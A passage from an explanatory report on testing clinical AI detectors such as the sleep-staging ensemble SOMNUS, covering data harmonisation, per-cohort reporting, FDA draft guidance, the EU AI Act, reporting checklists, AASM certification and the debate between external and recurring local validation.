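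Harmonising can remove difficult cases. When Dei Rossi and colleagues prepared their training cohorts, they left out nine recordings from one study and seven from MrOS because eye channels, reference channels or label files were missing. A clinic would still want a result for a night with a missing eye channel. In testing, they also skipped epochs that scorers had left unscored or given a label other than a sleep stage. They had little choice, because those epochs had no reference sleep stage to compare with the model's output.

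Signal preparation can also differ between test sets. The team otherwise added no filters, but for the two Dreem datasets they followed the original study's procedure, limiting the signals to 0.4–18 Hz and clipping extreme values. SOMNUS did well on both datasets, perhaps because the filter helped or because the recordings are easier to score.

Some benchmarks change how common each label is. Lu and colleagues take at most 40 samples of each class from each person. A night of sleep usually has hundreds of N2 epochs and far fewer N1 epochs. If every stage has at least 40 epochs, each makes up 20% of the sample. In the healthy Dreem volunteers, N1 took up about 7% of the night. Capping the samples is a fair way to compare models, but precision for N1 would be lower on whole nights.

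Testing on harmonised files can miss the ability a model's developers want to demonstrate. *SemPSG* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sleep model that reads each channel's name as text. The researchers trained the part that reads names to match different names for the same channel and to distinguish C3-M2 from M2-C3, which is the same signal upside down. Testing whether the model can do this requires files with their original, inconsistent channel names.

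Running the detector on both the original and harmonised versions of the same recordings helps separate file-handling problems from other causes of poor performance. If it does well on the harmonised files and badly on the originals, the fault lies in the import software or the settings, which may be easy to fix. If it does badly on both, better file handling will not be enough. The test on original files should also count the recordings that the software rejects, because a score of 0.80 on 90 nights does not include another ten that the detector could not open.

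### What to report for each cohort

One model can have several scores on the same dataset. For SOMNUS on the 25 healthy Dreem volunteers, Dei Rossi and colleagues report a macro F1 of 83.6% in their main results, 85.2% against the consensus of the four most reliable scorers, and 86% in a comparison that pools all epochs. All three are legitimate, but a reader who compares one with another team's figure has to know which it is.

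A report should therefore describe every test cohort separately. Dan and colleagues' SzCORE model card already has a separate entry for a detector trained on an independent dataset, which stops developers from merging internal and external results. The table gives the main items, with SOMNUS on the Danish dataset as an example.

| Item | SOMNUS on the Danish dataset |
|---|---|
| Role in development | Supplied no training data |
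| Size | 255 recordings |
| Patients | Possible, non-specific sleep disorders; no ages or sexes available |
| Equipment | Eight EEG and two EOG derivations; 256 Hz; 0.3–70 Hz |
| Preparation | Resampled, no extra filters |
| Labels | AASM rules |
| Score | Macro F1 of 80.3%, averaged over recordings |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 8.3 points between recordings |
| Score by class | Wake 98.3%, N1 50.0%, N2 85.7%, N3 78.6%, REM 89.5% |

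Other items are just as important:

- the number of people as well as recordings, and how many recordings the team excluded and why
- how many scorers labelled each recording, and at which centre
- whether the cohort was in any pretraining data, and how often the developers had tested on it before
- for detectors of events, the event rate, recall and false-positive rate at a threshold fixed in advance, with the rule for matching events

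Without ages for the Danish patients, researchers cannot match them to patients elsewhere, so a test on the dataset can reveal a fall in accuracy but not whether age caused it.

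## What regulators and reporting standards ask for, and the case for testing at each site

Neither the main American guidance on AI devices nor the EU's AI Act sets a minimum number of outside cohorts for testing a detector. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing at several sites, but only in draft guidance. The AI Act requires representative data, but its requirements will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Some researchers argue that even a strict rule would not be enough, because only testing a detector at a clinic can establish that it works there.

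### The American draft guidance

The FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell in the US. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product does not have to use AI, so a company could compare a new sleep-staging network with conventional scoring software, provided the network raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

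The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what companies should submit. In general, test data "should come from sites different from those used to develop" the software. Relying on a single site is "generally not appropriate", and at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate".

These are recommendations. In FDA guidance, "should" means "suggested or recommended, but not required", and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The draft mentions one related legal duty, to submit a plan for enrolling diverse participants in clinical studies of certain devices. That duty concerns who takes part in a new study, but many detectors are tested on existing recordings.

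Several of the other recommendations address problems from earlier sections. The FDA asks companies for:

- the sites that supplied the recordings, and the equipment they used
- how many clinicians labelled the data, how they settled disagreements and how much they varied
- results for subgroups of patients
- any difference between the version tested and the version released

Companies should also process test data only in ways that represent real use. Testing a detector on harmonised files and then selling it to clinics whose files are not harmonised would go against this advice.

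The FDA prefers American sites because foreign patients and medical practice may differ from those in the US. This preference could matter a great deal for sleep software. SOMNUS, the staging ensemble described earlier, did well on seven unseen datasets, but only two of them are American, so even this unusually broad test would fall short of the three-site suggestion. Testing at three sites is still a weak check, since scores from three cohorts give very little indication of how a detector will perform on a fourth.

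The draft dates from January 2025 and is marked "Not for Implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. The final wording may differ.

### The European duty and its new date

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets binding data requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Their training, validation and test sets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and must take into account what is "particular to the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. For a system that does not learn from data, such as a sleep scorer built from hand-written rules, these requirements apply only to the test sets.

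This is a legal duty to use suitable data, but it does not specify a number of sites or require a separate external test. A provider may also meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, so several narrow cohorts could presumably count together. It is less clear whether varied training cohorts could make up for a narrow test set. Allowing that would defeat much of the purpose of the requirements.

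Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires datasets to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", though the summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page leaves out that qualification. An absolute requirement would be impossible to meet in sleep medicine, where ten experienced scorers all chose the same stage in fewer than half of epochs.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU AI Act's duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was a delay in preparing the technical standards that providers would use to comply. The amendment removed machinery from this part of the Act but kept medical devices in it.

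Many detectors may remain exempt from the duty for much longer, because the Act will apply to systems on the market before the new date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. This could affect some public hospitals, depending on how regulators interpret "public authorities".

The requirements could change again before 2028. The European Union has given the Commission power to limit duties under the Act where product law already offers equivalent protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* also describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make the medical device rules the main framework for these products.

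### Reporting guidelines

TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report the number and location of the centres, how representative the data are, and any differences between the development and evaluation data. They also report how performance varied between hospitals if they examined it.

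Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published STARD-AI, a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Such studies compare a test's results with a reference standard, much as sleep researchers compare a detector with a scorer. Under STARD-AI, researchers should report details of the datasets, the AI test and its evaluation, and include some discussion of bias and fairness.

A study at one hospital can fully comply with either guideline by clearly stating that it used only one site. The guidelines help readers recognise a narrow test but do not require a broader one. They are enforced only when journals require authors to complete the checklists.

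### A certificate for sleep-scoring software

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), which writes the scoring manual, now runs an *Autoscoring Certification Program* that is much closer to an independent external test. Companies submit software that scores overnight recordings, and the academy compares the software's output with labels from a panel of 14 registered sleep technologists. The test set contains more than 140 recordings of adult patients from accredited sleep centres. Companies can seek certification for sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and leg movements, separately or together.

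AASM's new certification covers much more than the pilot that began in 2023, which covered only sleep stages. For the pilot, AASM had 11 scorers label just over 100 recordings from many institutions. AASM's *Full PSG Autoscoring Certification Program* describes the new test set as multi-site, and the software has to work on raw, unscored full-night recordings.

The AASM presents its certificate as a supplement to FDA clearance. It says 510(k) applications tend to rely on data that companies collected themselves, which can mean small samples and routine cases. This claim is consistent with the gap between developers' own scores and independent ones in the seizure challenge, but the AASM is also promoting its own programme.

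The first software on the certified list is EnsoData's EnsoSleep v8.3, which holds all four certificates from October 2026 to October 2029. The certificates mean that the academy judged this version to have scored adult laboratory recordings about as well as people do. A sleep centre cannot tell how well it scored them, because the programme's page lists no scores and directs questions about the certification standards to an email address. The certificates also do not cover children, whose sleep was much harder to score for a network trained on adults.

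Three years is also long enough for a centre to replace its amplifiers, or for the academy to change its scoring rules, as it has done several times for hypopnoeas.

The rules and standards compare as follows.

| | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of test data |
|---|---|---|
| US draft guidance | Recommendation, not yet final | Sites not used in development; three or more US sites "may be appropriate" |
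| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Legal duty, reaching medical devices on 2 August 2028 | Representative of the intended patients and setting; no number of sites |
| TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI | Good practice, unless a journal insists | A full description; no minimum |
| AASM certification | Voluntary | The academy's own test set of more than 140 adult recordings |

### What companies have published

The evidence that companies make public falls well short of the FDA's suggestions. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for studies of each device's effect on patients. They then took the trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries, looked them up in the ClinicalTrials.gov register, and searched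 for papers reporting the results.

The team could link a registered trial to only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%). Radiology had three trials for 1,059 devices, while neurology had six for 62. The figures on study design and participants cover only these 34 trials.

| Feature | Trials, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Collected data prospectively | 30 |
| Fewer than 100 participants | 9 |
| 100 to 500 participants | 16 |
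| More than 500 participants | 9 |
| US only | 23 |
| Reported results for any subgroup | 9 |
| Main measure was accuracy or another indirect measure | 28 |
| Main measure was an outcome for patients, such as survival | 3 |
| Sponsored by a company | 32 |

Even in this small group, whose makers had chosen to register a trial, only five trials reported results by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity. Many trials also excluded people, such as children, pregnant women and people who do not speak English. Some of the exclusion percentages are based on very few trials. For example, the 33% of radiology trials that excluded pregnant women is one trial out of three.

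The abstract describes 62% of the studies as observational. Readers can't check that figure against the paper's main table, which sorts trials only into prospective and retrospective.

The other 1,323 devices may still have been tested. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not look systematically for unregistered studies, and they acknowledge that companies may hold unpublished ones. A company can also test a detector on archived recordings without registering a study. For a sleep-staging detector, a good test on archived recordings from ten hospitals would show more about how it performs at new sites than a registered trial at one hospital. The study's strongest finding is that almost nobody has measured patients' health when testing these devices.

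*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. Public documents gave the number of study sites for only 127 of them (18.4%). Those devices had a median of four sites, and the middle half had between two and seven.

Roughly 9% to 14% of all 691 devices publicly met the three-site suggestion. At least half of the 127 had four or more sites and at least a quarter had two or fewer, so between 64 and 95 had three or more. The true share may be higher, because a company can test at several sites without naming them in public, or lower, because some of the named sites may also have supplied training data.

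The public documents gave even less information about patients. They reported demographic details for only 31 of the 691 devices (4.5%) and a sample size for 323 (46.7%), where the median was 300. A hospital could rarely have learned from these documents whether a device had worked on patients like its own.

### The argument that no external test is enough

Better enforcement would give hospitals more external tests, but three well-known papers raise doubts about how much those tests can establish. In the most sweeping of them, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that we should expect a model's performance to vary, because patients differ between places, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. A good result at one hospital, or at five, describes those hospitals at the time of the test. Calling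 the model "validated" wrongly suggests that this performance is a permanent property of the model.

The results in earlier sections fit this well. Both tests of the seizure detector EventNet were external, but it did far better on the Siena recordings than on those from Filadelfia, and neither score is its true accuracy.

In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) object that requiring models to work everywhere can lead researchers to overlook models that would be useful in a particular setting. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test at night only when they are worried about a patient. A model could use the time of the test to predict which patients will get worse. It might fail at a hospital that runs the test on everyone at midnight, but that would not be a reason for the first hospital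 to stop using it.

In the Bern experiment with U-Sleep, the network trained only on Bern's recordings did better at Bern than the one trained on the public cohorts, but worse on the public test recordings. Choosing the network with the better average over many cohorts would have left Bern with the one that did worse on its own recordings.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own data before using it, and repeat the test regularly for as long as the model is in use. Repetition is essential to their argument because even a local test uses data from the past, and a hospital that tests a model in January may have new equipment or different patients by December.

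Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Either a local test before installation or a decent external test before the program went on sale would probably have revealed the problem. Supporters of local testing could therefore cite this case, but it does not favour local testing over external testing.

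### Can a small clinic label enough recordings?

Testing a sleep-staging model at each site takes less staff time and data than one might expect, which weakens the objection that most clinics have too little of either. Within a cohort, SOMNUS's macro F1 scores typically varied between recordings with a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. The table assumes a standard deviation of 10 points, one night from each of n randomly chosen patients, and half an hour to an hour to score each night. The third column is t × 10 / √n, where t is the usual multiplier for a sample of that size.

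| Nights labelled | Scoring time | 95% confidence interval for the clinic's average | Chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5–5 hours | ± 12.4 points | 90% |
| 10 | 5–10 hours | ± 7.2 points | 82% |
| 25 | 12.5–25 hours | ± 4.1 points | 60% |
| 50 | 25–50 hours | ± 2.8 points | 36% |
| 100 | 50–100 hours | ± 2.0 points | 13% |

Five nights scored at the clinic estimate the clinic's average about as precisely as SOMNUS's results on seven outside cohorts do, which left an interval of 13 points either way. Many clinics wouldn't need to do extra scoring, because they have years of hand-scored nights in their archives. They should avoid nights on which the scorer only corrected another program's output, since those labels may favour that program.

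Collecting enough seizures is much harder. The Filadelfia recordings contain 2.2 seizures a day, so a hospital with similar patients would need about 45 days of recording to collect 100, and somebody would have to review all of it. Every patient in that dataset had at least one seizure, so an ordinary ward would need longer. If the hospital stopped at 20 seizures, each from a different patient, and the detector found ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 30% to 70%, which is too wide to help much in deciding whether to buy the detector.

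Label quality is a problem for clinics of any size. A clinic's test usually relies on its own scorers, and the arousal detector's score in Iceland depended heavily on which of the ten scorers supplied the reference. A clinic with one unusual scorer could reject a good detector, or accept a poor one that happened to match that person's scoring. If a second person scored some of the nights, the clinic could at least see how much the result depends on the scorer.

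### Rare patients and shared failures

A single clinic cannot easily label enough nights to measure accuracy in a small patient group, as the last column of the table shows. If a group makes up 2% of its patients, a clinic that labels 50 nights has a 36% chance of including nobody from that group. With 100 nights, it would expect to include two people from the group, which is still far too few.

Pooling cohorts is the only realistic way to study rare patient groups. AnySleep's developers had recordings from 260 people with narcolepsy across several cohorts, a number few clinics could match. Results for those patients may not carry over exactly to a new clinic, but they are better than none. A clinic can also deliberately include more test nights from rare groups, if it reports those groups separately or weights them when calculating the average.

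One multi-cohort test can also save thousands of clinics from each having to discover that the same program is bad. The AASM accredits 2,300 sleep centres. If each labelled 25 nights to test the program, the labelling would take between 29,000 and 58,000 hours in total. Similarly, hospitals don't need their own data to rule out the detectors that raised the most false alarms in the seizure challenge.

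A local test, like an external one, can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as identifying pneumothorax by the chest drains visible on X-rays. Reporting results separately for patients without drains can expose this shortcut in either test, and a large collection from many hospitals is more likely than a local dataset to include enough of these patients.

### Using both kinds of test

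The two approaches are compatible because they inform different decisions. A regulator decides whether a company may sell a detector to any hospital in the country, so it needs to know how much performance varies between hospitals. A hospital decides whether to use the detector on its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to run more external tests to measure the variation between hospitals, but Youssef and colleagues propose replacing these tests.

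A clinic can combine the two kinds of evidence in one estimate. Let τ be the standard deviation between sites in the external tests, s the standard deviation between recordings at the clinic, and n the number of nights that the clinic has labelled. If the clinic resembles the external sites, a sensible estimate of its average score is

estimate = w × local average + (1 − w) × external average

where w = τ² / (τ² + s² / n)

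With τ = 5 and s = 10, the two averages count equally after four local nights. With ten nights w is 0.71, and with 50 it is 0.93. So if the external average is 76 and the clinic's first ten nights average 66, the best guess is about 69. The external tests keep the clinic from overreacting to a few bad nights, and their influence fades as local evidence grows. A children's hospital using results from adults should give them less weight from the start.

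Abulibdeh and colleagues also propose using both. They would require a test on diverse existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and then a trial measuring patients' health, with at least 2,000 people at several centres. Hospitals would check products against local standards and track their performance over time. The order is sensible, but the sample sizes are less convincing. They defend the threshold of 500 partly by noting that most current trials fall below it, which doesn't show that 500 is enough. The number of sites matters more than the number of patients for predicting performance at a new hospital, and all 500 could come from one site.

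Repeated local tests also need planning. Suppose a clinic labels 25 new nights each year, and scores vary between nights with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two years' averages then has a standard error of 10 × √(2/25) = 2.8 points, so a fall of less than about six points could easily be chance. A software update is easier to check, because the clinic can compare the old and new versions night by night on the same labelled recordings. To measure the effect of a new amplifier, the clinic needs new recordings.

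People still disagree about whether to allow a detector that works well at one hospital and badly at most others. Futoma and colleagues would let that hospital use it, and the Bern results suggest that patients there could benefit. A regulator could still reasonably refuse to let a company sell it nationwide, because the smallest clinics would be the least able to find out that it did not work for them.
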